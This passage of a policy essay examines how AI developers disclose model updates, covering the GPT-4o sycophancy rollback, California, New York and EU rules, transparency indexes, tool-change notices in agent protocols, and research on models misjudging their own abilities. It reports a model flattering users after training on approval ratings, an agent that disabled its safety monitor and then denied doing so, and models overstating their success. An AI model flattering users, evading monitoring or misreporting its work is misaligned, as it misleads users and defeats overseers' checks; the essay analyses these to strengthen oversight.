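The best-documented failure of release notes involved the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably pushed the model towards agreement. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its main reward, which had been holding this tendency back. The new version complimented users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged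 them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Its standard tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none that it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.
- Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, and they seemed to like it.
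- Some of its expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn good ones. The testers' doubts were the only warning that did not depend on users' approval. OpenAI released the update despite them, which it later called "the wrong call".

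On 25 April, OpenAI announced in its release notes that GPT-4o would choose better when to save memories and solve more science and mathematics problems, but it published no new benchmark results. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025).

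A user who had read all of this would have had no reason to be suspicious when ChatGPT suddenly took her side in every quarrel with her sister. The notes didn't mention that OpenAI had started using thumbs-up ratings as a reward in training, which was the most useful fact for predicting what would happen. A Reward Report is meant to contain this kind of information. It might not have prevented the release, but an outside reader who knew about the new reward could have guessed the danger.

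By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a release note dated 29 April, OpenAI told users that it had reversed the update because of "overly agreeable responses".

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

On 2 May, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had not contained enough information. It promised to announce later updates to the models in ChatGPT, whether "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations.

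OpenAI has kept the first promise only in part, though its release notes have improved. In August 2024, it announced a GPT-4o update with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. Most updates since May 2025 have come with at least a paragraph about what should improve.

However, OpenAI has had lapses. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, it announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model released less than a week earlier. Its monitoring had detected more flagged content. *Model Release Notes* has no entry for the release, so anyone relying on that page learned of the update only when OpenAI reversed it.

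A longer delay followed in 2026. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings, and by mistake it also reduced the time at the "Extended" setting, which people choose for hard problems. The release notes first mention this on 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake. For 25 days, subscribers who had chosen "Extended" got less thinking time than they had asked for. OpenAI had promised to communicate even subtle changes that affect how people use ChatGPT. A user with a hard problem would care about the effect on her answers, even if OpenAI might call this a change of settings and not an update to the model.

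OpenAI kept the second promise at first. In its June 2025 note on an improved voice mode, it warned of occasional drops in audio quality and of invented sounds resembling adverts or background music. Seven later notes, from October 2025 to August 2026, cover updates to GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and none explains a known limitation of the updated model. In the note of 28 May 2026, OpenAI gave users useful notice that they would lose a writing tool called canvas, but didn't tell them where the new model makes mistakes. OpenAI did publish test results for the October 2025 update later in October, in an addendum to GPT-5's system card.

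In April 2025, OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so it had no figure to publish. But it could have told users that it was training on their ratings and that some testers had doubts about the resulting model.

### Transparency reports in California and New York

California turned part of this voluntary practice into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

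A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include all of this in a system card.

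The statute does not define "substantially modified". A large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification requires a new report. The developer therefore sets its own threshold, although anyone can read it and the state can penalise a large developer that does not follow its framework. A cautious company might choose a rise in measured ability on dangerous tasks. An update that made the model much more flattering but no better at those tasks would then not need a report.

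A new report might not help an ordinary user much. The law defines catastrophic risk by events such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so sycophancy is unlikely to be reported as one. The report also lists intended uses rather than abilities, and the developer does not have to compare the new version with the old one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add little to this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it. The amended version closely follows California's approach and has the same trigger, a new or substantially modified frontier model. It differs mainly in enforcement. Large developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations,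 compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Federal law could still override both statutes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so both laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### The European rules on general-purpose models

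The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to keep two sets of documents up to date. One is technical documentation, which regulators can request. The other must let companies that build products on the model understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

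The second set of documentation could help the doorbell's maker a great deal. If its supplier improves the face-matching model so that it can also estimate a visitor's age, the supplier has to update the documentation and make it available to the maker. Nothing in this part of the Act requires either company to tell the owner. The public gets a summary of the data used for training, which would not help the owner work out what her camera can now do.

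A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to revise their documentation when the model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. If a company that builds on the model asks for more information, the signatory should normally provide it within 14 days. The ten-year rule partly makes up for old models becoming unavailable. In 2033, a regulator may not be able to run the 2026 version of a model but could still request the developer's documentation for it.

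The code is stricter about models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must update it if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the reason is a change they are making to the model, they must finish the update before they release the change. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Developers publish a shortened version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

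| Rule | What requires a new or updated document | Who can see it | What an ordinary buyer is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone who visits the developer's website | Nothing directly |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone who visits the developer's website | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | A change that makes the documentation out of date | Regulators on request, and companies building on the model | Nothing |
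| Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | A change that undermines the case for accepting the risks, or six months for leading models | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Nothing directly |

The European approach is better suited to frequent updates because a provider has to keep its documents current, even for changes it considers minor. California's reports are easier for the public to find. A subscriber in the EU may still be entitled to a message under the contract rule in Article 19, but that duty falls on the company that sells the service, which may not have trained the model.

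### How much companies publish

The broadest measure of developers' openness is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their best-known model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers searched for public information about the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4%. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

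The average final score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, whose average was 36.

The fall overstates how much companies' behaviour got worse, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter. Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

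Only two of the questions deal directly with later changes: whether the company has published a policy on versions and their retirement, and whether it has published a change log. A company could earn both points without messaging a single user. IBM's high score shows that a developer can be open about nearly everything the index covers, but it doesn't show that IBM's customers hear about new abilities.

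For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025, filling in 45 fields for each. They gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concerned safety and testing, and 135 of their 240 entries across all the agents were empty (56%). The share of empty entries was highest for agents sold to businesses (66%) and lowest for chat assistants (44%). Twenty-five of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Nine had published scores on capability tests, often without matching safety results from their developers.

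Staufer and colleagues counted only what they could find in public, so an empty field does not prove that a company did no testing. They also chose to leave out information about the underlying model, so an agent built on a well-documented model can still have many empty fields. That choice is reasonable, because the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments showed that the same model can do far more in one agent than in another. Yet only four products in the index had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

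### Late and missing cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the release had been experimental. Even if that description was accurate, people using the experimental release needed to know the model's limits at least as much as later users did.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025, it said that the model did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model. A month later it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and directed readers to a web page with the results of its standard safety tests. The page is a fair substitute for a system card for a researcher who wants to know whether the model is dangerous, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how this version differs from the one she used last week.

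OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 and referred readers to the system card for o3, explaining that both products use the same underlying model. But o3-pro spends longer reasoning, and OpenAI reported in the same note that reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category they tested. If the extra reasoning improves its answers about science, it might also improve its answers about poisons, and the results for o3 would not show that.

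SB 53 leaves less room for some of these explanations. A large developer can no longer skip the report for a new model above the computing threshold by saying it is not a frontier model. The "experimental" label might still work, because the law does not count sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as a release. A court would probably look at what users were doing with the model, and millions of people writing emails with it would not be mainly evaluating it.

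### From the model's card to the owner's product

Even if published promptly, these documents may not serve product owners well. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that model cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. The owner of a product built on the model is in a similar position and may not know which model it uses.

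HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, runs only on OpenAI's models and chooses among them automatically, according to Staufer and colleagues. Suppose an estate agency uses Breeze to answer tenants' enquiries, and OpenAI changes the underlying model. OpenAI knows how it changed the model but not that the agency depends on it. HubSpot knows its customers but can't see everything that happens inside the model. The agency knows what its tenants ask but may not know that anything has changed. Even if each company published accurate documents about its own part, the tenants would not be told about the change.

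The maker of a product has to translate the model's documentation into a description of the product. Suppose the supplier of a doorbell camera's model reports that a new version recognises 20% more faces in poor light. The supplier cannot tell the owner how this affects her, because it doesn't know that her camera is connected to a lock. The doorbell's maker does know, and could tell her that the camera will now name visitors after dark, that it still confuses close relatives, and that she should turn off automatic unlocking at night. To write this, the maker needs the supplier's test results before the new model is installed in her doorbell, not just an entry recording that the model has been updated.

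## Disclosure by the system itself

A conversational AI product could tell users how it has changed. A parent could ask her child's homework assistant what it can do now that it couldn't do in September, without having to find release notes or know which company trained the model. How much she should trust the answer depends on where the assistant gets its information.

When an AI product is asked what it can do, the answer might come from a record kept by ordinary software around the model, such as a log of every file an agent saves. It might come from a declaration, which is a list of abilities that the developer publishes in a standard format for other programs to read. Or the model might compose the answer from its training and the text it has been given.

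A record is good evidence that something happened, but an entry that an agent saved a file called "pay" does not show what the file can do. A declaration can include that information, if the developer keeps the declaration accurate. The model can explain either to the parent in plain words, but its explanation can be wrong.

### How a program learns that its tools have changed

Many AI applications connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tools' developer runs a server that lists the tools and describes each one. A client, a program inside the chatbot or other application, fetches the list so that the model can use the tools.

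Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), part of the specification released in July 2026, explains how a client hears about a change:

1. The client opens a connection to the server and asks for notices about the tool list.
2. The server replies with the kinds of notice it agrees to send, leaving out any that it doesn't support.
3. When the tools change, the server sends a notice over that connection.
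4. The client fetches the list again to find out what is different.

The Model Context Protocol specification forbids a server to send any kind of notice that the client has not requested. The protocol's guide for Python programmers adds that announcing a change does nothing when nobody has subscribed.

As a fallback, the July revision also gives every tool list a time for which the client can treat it as fresh, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If that time is an hour, a client that fetches a new list whenever the old one expires will find a new tool within an hour, even if it never asked for notices. The time is only a hint, so a client may keep an old list for longer.

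Some clients have ignored the notices. In *MCP*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, users complained that its command-line version did not act on a changed tool list until they restarted the session. A program can therefore have outdated information about its own abilities.

### An email assistant that gains a payment tool

Suppose a translator connects a chatbot to her email service and approves three tools, which search her mail, read it and draft replies. The service later adds a fourth tool that pays invoices with the bank card she uses for her subscription.

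| Event | Program that gets the information | What the translator sees |
|---|---|---|
| The email service adds the payment tool | Its own server | Nothing |
| The server sends a notice that the list has changed | The chatbot's client, if it asked for such notices | Nothing, unless the chatbot's maker chose to show it |
| The client fetches the new list | The client | A request for approval, if the chatbot's maker built one |
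| The client passes the list to the model | The model | Nothing, unless she asks or the model mentions it |
| The model uses the tool to pay an invoice | The email service's server | A request to confirm the payment, if the email service built one |

The rules on subscriptions cover only servers and clients, so a chatbot can follow them without ever telling its user that it can now spend her money. Some products do more. The business versions of ChatGPT, for example, leave an app's new actions off until an administrator allows them. But PromptArmor's survey of connectors suggests that users seldom hear about such changes.

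The last row of the table depends on another protocol feature. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can answer a request with a question for the user, and the client then repeats the request with the user's reply attached. In the same announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase says the company's tools will be able to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

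If the email service does the same, the translator may first learn about the payment tool when a request to approve €480 for a printer appears on her screen. The request protects her money, but it comes late and is rather alarming. It also depends on the email service, which may have little reason to interrupt its own payments.

A developer can also reword the description of an approved tool, which can change when the assistant uses the tool. A client that compares only tool names would miss this. It could instead save each description when the user approves the tool and ask for approval again if the text changes in a way that matters.

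### What an agent's card declares

Agents can also hand work to other agents, often from different companies. Google published a standard for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the standard, says more than 150 organisations support it.

Each agent has a card, a file at a fixed web address that other programs can fetch. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name, description, version and skills. Each skill needs its own name and description. If the translator's bookkeeping program hands tasks to her email assistant, the program could read the assistant's card in May and find a skill called "draft replies", then read it again in July and also find "pay invoices".

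The card is useful only if the developer updates it. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a reference for programmers, defines the version field only as "The version of the agent", which leaves unclear whether a new tool requires a new version number. A developer could also treat paying invoices as part of an existing skill called "handle correspondence".

Some cards don't cover tools. Storyteq, which sells marketing software, tells programmers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or the choice of model in its agents' cards. A Storyteq agent could therefore gain a payment tool while its card stayed the same and remained valid.

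A developer can sign a card with a cryptographic key. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the receiving program fetches the matching public key and checks the signature against the card's contents. This shows whether anybody has altered the card since the developer signed it, but not whether the developer left something out.

Both standards also fail to cover tools that an agent makes for itself. Suppose the email assistant writes a script that logs in to the translator's bank and pays her invoices, then saves it for next month. No server has changed its list, so no client gets a notice, and the card stays the same until somebody edits it. Software around the agent can still log the new file and every website the script visits, so that the translator doesn't have to rely on the assistant's own account.

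ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor in October and then falsely told the user that it had not. This is a good reason to check an agent's statements against records it cannot edit.

### Whether models can predict their own success

An honest model can still mislead its user if it doesn't know what it can do. Researchers have tested models' knowledge of their own abilities mostly by asking them to estimate their chance of completing a task and comparing the estimates with the results.

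Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting any. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't.

In a second experiment, each model received offers of nine paid jobs in a row, with access to the results of its earlier jobs. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model had an even chance of being able to do each job. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the jobs and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. After nine jobs, all the models still overestimated their chances of success. Their choices made sense given their estimates, so the poor choices resulted from overestimating.

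Checking finished work does not solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each attempt 100 larger programming tasks, then had a second copy of the same model review each solution. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model a harder task. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. After they removed unclear or already solved problems, 87 remained.

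| Study | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

Solving nine open conjectures is remarkable, but the model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54. The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems probably widens the gap, because a model that picks the problems it rates itself most likely to solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

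The estimates were still useful for ranking. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one the higher chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The reviews by Kaddour and colleagues ranked much less well, at 51% to 58% on the same measure. So a parent may have more reason to trust the claim "I'm better at geometry than at essays" than the claim "I can solve this".

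The instructions given to a reviewing model also affect its estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for bugs before estimating the chance that the work was correct, the share of failed tasks that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, an ordinary review gave a faulty patch an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting review found that another part of the program would discard the patch's output, and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so they were no better at identifying the failures.

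Small models, which a maker might prefer to run inside a device, can be further off. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that forecasts for command-line tasks were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models controlling embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, also overestimated how much of a task they had completed, even after the task was over.

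AI systems can underrate their abilities as well as overrate them. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming projects by an average of 20 percentage points. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes claiming a score in the mid-90s when the true one was below 50, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. A vendor therefore can't correct these estimates by always subtracting 20 points. Replacing a product's model changes the product's abilities and may also change how it misjudges them, so a correction worked out for the old model could make the new one's estimates less accurate.

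None of these experiments tested whether a model could detect an ability it had just gained. But they suggest that if vendors relied on models to do this, many models would report abilities they don't reliably have, and a cautious model might omit some it does have.

### What a model knows about its behaviour, version and tools

Parents may care more about what a homework assistant will do than what it can do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with measurements from nine sets of tests, which checked, for example, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They scored each prediction by its correlation with the measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

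Models that had only a description of the situation scored 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the score to 0.24, but they did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Their answers seem to draw on how AI assistants usually behave, and little on information specific to themselves. The answers were more flattering when the question asked about "you".

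Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model a record of its own past behaviour and gave the same record to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behaviour better than they did themselves, at 0.28 against 0.19. A vendor that has such a record would do well to give it to another system. Training a model on its own record improved some of its predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training. The same problem could arise whenever a vendor trains a self-description into a model and then updates the model.

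A model's statements about its version are no more reliable. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash apparently never named itself, though it usually said that Google had trained it. The same paper reports that the models' public web versions appear to receive written instructions about who they are, so a chatbot that correctly gives its version is probably repeating its vendor's text. Users can also prompt models into giving wrong answers. *STEMMA* (2026) describes prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, which led some to claim that they came from another developer.

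New tools are the easiest change for a model to report, because the application normally gives it a list of them. If the translator asks her assistant in July whether it can pay bills, it can check the list. But she has to think to ask, and the list covers only tools. It would not show that a new model has made the assistant good at imitating her writing style.

### What developers ask their models to say

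OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant to say so explicitly when it cannot carry out an instruction. That rule covers missing abilities and gives the assistant no reason to mention new ones. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section whose title, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", covers what the assistant can do as well as what it cannot.

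The October 2025 version shows the limits of such a rule. A business that builds on OpenAI's model can give it instructions that outrank the customer's, and an exception for privileged information limits how fully the assistant explains what it cannot do. In these products the assistant also "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user separate from the business, so a shop's chatbot could follow its instructions faithfully and still have no indication that there is a customer to inform. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

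In the same document, OpenAI commits to being more open when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour in products such as ChatGPT, especially where this may affect people's fundamental rights. It encourages other businesses that use its models to do the same but does not require it.

Rules against self-improvement could matter more for agents that make their own tools. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) observes that published rules forbid models to pursue self-enhancement but don't define the "self". The email assistant that saves a bank script has enhanced itself if the self is the whole agent, including its files, but not if it is only the model's weights. A developer could avoid this question by listing the changes that an agent must report, such as saving any program that can spend money or send data elsewhere.

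### Who owes the notice when a system changes itself

Every legal duty described so far falls on a person or a company. Section 10 of the Restatement applies to sellers, Article 19 of the EU's digital-content directive to traders, and the AI Act to providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. On this view, an AI system is only a way for a company to give notice, like a letter or a warning light. This view fits OpenAI's description of its assistant as "fundamentally a tool".

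The company is therefore responsible for the system's mistakes. If the email assistant tells the translator that it cannot make payments when it can, the vendor has made a false statement about its product, even if nobody intended to deceive her. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own words.

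A clear message from the assistant could also satisfy the vendor's duty, since compliance with the laws depends mostly on whether the right person gets the right information in time. The vendor would be wise to keep a copy. If the duty covers people other than the user, such as a client whose invoices the assistant now handles, they would need a separate message.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an alternative, which was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The idea is attractive because a system that changes itself in a customer's home may do harm that no human chose or could easily have foreseen, and the robot's own insurance fund could at least pay the victim.

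That argument is about compensation, and it works poorly for disclosure. Fining the robot's fund would make a notice more likely only if some company had to refill the fund, and that company would then bear the duty. The EU did not adopt the idea, and its new liability directive holds manufacturers responsible for products that learn.

The more practical dispute is over who owes the notice. If the assistant runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can see what it saves and should have to give notice. If a business runs an agent on its own server and holds the logs, it is better placed than the vendor to warn its staff and customers. The AI Act's monitoring and logging duties for deployers roughly follow this approach.

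The vendor should still bear some responsibility, because it decided to let the agent change itself and chose whether the agent would keep a record. An agent that can save a payment script but cannot alert anyone was arguably defective when sold. On this view, the vendor's failure dates from the sale, whether or not it knew about the particular script. A private customer who lets an agent learn at home has much less responsibility, since she may have no logs and no idea what to look for.

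### Announcing a new ability or keeping it off

When an agent gains a new ability, the vendor could let the agent use it at once and tell the user, or block the ability until the user agrees. If a translator's agent saves a script that sorts her receipts by date, the first approach lets her benefit immediately, and a line in a weekly summary is enough notice. But if the script pays invoices, the money may be gone before she reads the summary.

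With blocking, the vendor bears the risk that the user doesn't reply. If the translator is on holiday and ignores the message, nothing happens to her account. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) describe something close to this for shopping. The user starts by asking her agent to add a bank card to a wallet, and without a card the agent can't pay for anything. The order against Vizio on viewing data works in a similar way.

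The drawback is that an agent that saves 30 small scripts in a week could ask 30 times, and people who see too many consent screens may stop reading them. It would make more sense to block an ability until the user consents only if it could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as by spending money, deleting files, recording people or sending private data to someone new, and to announce the rest.

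Blocking a payment script may also fail to prevent payments, because the agent that wrote it can probably write it again or carry out the same steps without saving anything. The block has to apply to the bank account, and software outside the agent's control has to enforce it. The translator would then decide whether her assistant may spend money at all, which is easier to judge than whether a particular script is safe.

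Some abilities have no such switch. If a new model is more persuasive or better at guessing a person's age from a photograph, that ability is spread through its weights, and the vendor can't withhold it the way it could withhold a tool. The vendor can train the model to refuse certain requests or offer the old version for a while. Otherwise it can only tell the user, and it should base the announcement on its own tests of both versions, even if the assistant delivers it.

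## Whether notices reach users and help them

A vendor that cannot withhold a capability can only tell people about it, and most of the legal duties also require someone to send a message. A message protects its recipient only if it arrives and she sees it, understands it, believes it and acts on it, for example by changing a setting.

Suppose a doorbell maker turns on face matching for 10,000 owners and sends each of them a message. All of the owners would turn the feature off if they understood it. The rates in this table are invented.

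| Step | Share of owners who pass it | Owners left |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | 90% | 9,000 |
| The owner sees it | 50% | 4,500 |
| She understands it | 60% | 2,700 |
| She believes it | 80% | 2,160 |
| She turns the feature off | 50% | 1,080 |

No single rate is terrible, but together they leave only 10.8% of the owners with the setting they want. The maker would gain most by improving the weakest steps. If 90% of the people who received the message saw it, 1,944 owners would turn the feature off, compared with only 1,350 if every owner who understood the message believed it.

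### What people read

The best-known experiment on whether people read notices tested the terms they accept when joining a website. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. The volunteers were undergraduates in a communications class, according to the consumer-law blogger Sovern. The abstract reports that 74% skipped the privacy policy. Those who did read spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that should take 30 minutes, and 51 seconds on terms of service that should take 16 minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *Social media users found signing without reading fine print*, 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child.

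Older people did little better. In *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, and 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

Real shoppers read even less than the participants in these experiments, although the participants were not joining a real service and so had less reason to read carefully. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

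These results are strong evidence against relying on terms of service to announce a new ability. They are less relevant to a short message about one feature, which takes seconds to read and may give the owner something to do. Research on update notes is more relevant to such messages. *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates* (Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens, 2024) analysed 48 responses to a survey of Windows users. Almost 60% scarcely read the information provided with an update, and only about 30% knew what an update would change.

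Better information seemed to help. Participants' average score for willingness to update rose from 2.5 to 3.7 when they saw how many known security flaws a program had, and to 4.1 when they saw a risk score. They also said they would update within two weeks instead of about a month. But the group was small and highly educated, and the study recorded what people said they would do rather than whether they updated. Each person also answered both with and without the extra information, so many could probably guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

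A consent screen interrupts people, but many still agree without reading the terms. Obar argues in ProMarket that "clickwraps", the buttons and boxes people click to accept terms, help them get past the text quickly. YFile, York University's news site, reports that 77.6% of participants in the study of older adults agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. If a maker puts an "Agree" button under a long description of face matching, many people will click it without knowing what they have agreed to.

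### Whether users would notice anyway

Notices would matter less if people could tell that a product had changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested this with face recognition. They asked 252 people to find matches for portraits from the American Civil War over eight rounds, and secretly chose either an old or a new Microsoft model for each round. After every round except the first, participants said whether the model had changed.

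Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They caught 57% of the real changes but recognised only 38% of the cases where the model had stayed the same. They did this poorly even though the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches per search, the new one returned about 20, and they could see those counts side by side. The portrait usually changed between rounds too, which made the comparison harder, but a doorbell's owner has the same difficulty because different people come to her door. She can't be expected to work out from a few odd alerts that the maker has replaced the model.

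### What recalls show about acting on a notice

Product recalls provide the best figures on whether people act on notices, because companies count how many owners get a repair, replacement or refund. American carmakers have to write to the owners of recalled cars. The *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, found that 61% of the vehicles recalled by major makers between 2010 and 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. The rate was roughly 80% when the maker could offer a repair within 60 days, and roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year. Part of this gap may reflect the enormous recall of Takata airbags, which involved many old cars and a shortage of parts, but owners can also easily forget a warning that arrives long before they can act on it.

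The results for cheaper products are much worse. Staff of the CPSC, the American consumer product regulator, analysed 865 closed recall cases (*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018). On average, owners returned or corrected about 6% of the products they had. The rate was 6% when the company relied on a press release and about 50% when it could contact virtually every buyer directly. Direct contact may not explain the whole gap, because products that companies can trace tend to differ from those they can't. The rate also varied with price, from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more.

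These rates probably understate how many people heed a notice. The GAO, the American government's auditor, points out that someone who hears that a $10 toy is dangerous may throw it away, which does not count as a success. The CPSC adds that some people keep the product but use it more carefully. Even so, people died after the recall announcement in three of the 865 cases.

A much higher rate is possible. Under pressure from consumer groups, regulators and the media, Samsung recovered 97% of the units in one American recall by combining several measures, according to Consumers International's *Rapid recall*.

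The maker of a connected doorbell can contact its owners directly, so the 50% figure is a better guide for it than the 6% figure. Turning off a setting is also much easier than posting a product back. But recall notices are about a danger to the owner, and most notices about new abilities would not be.

### The case against mandated disclosure

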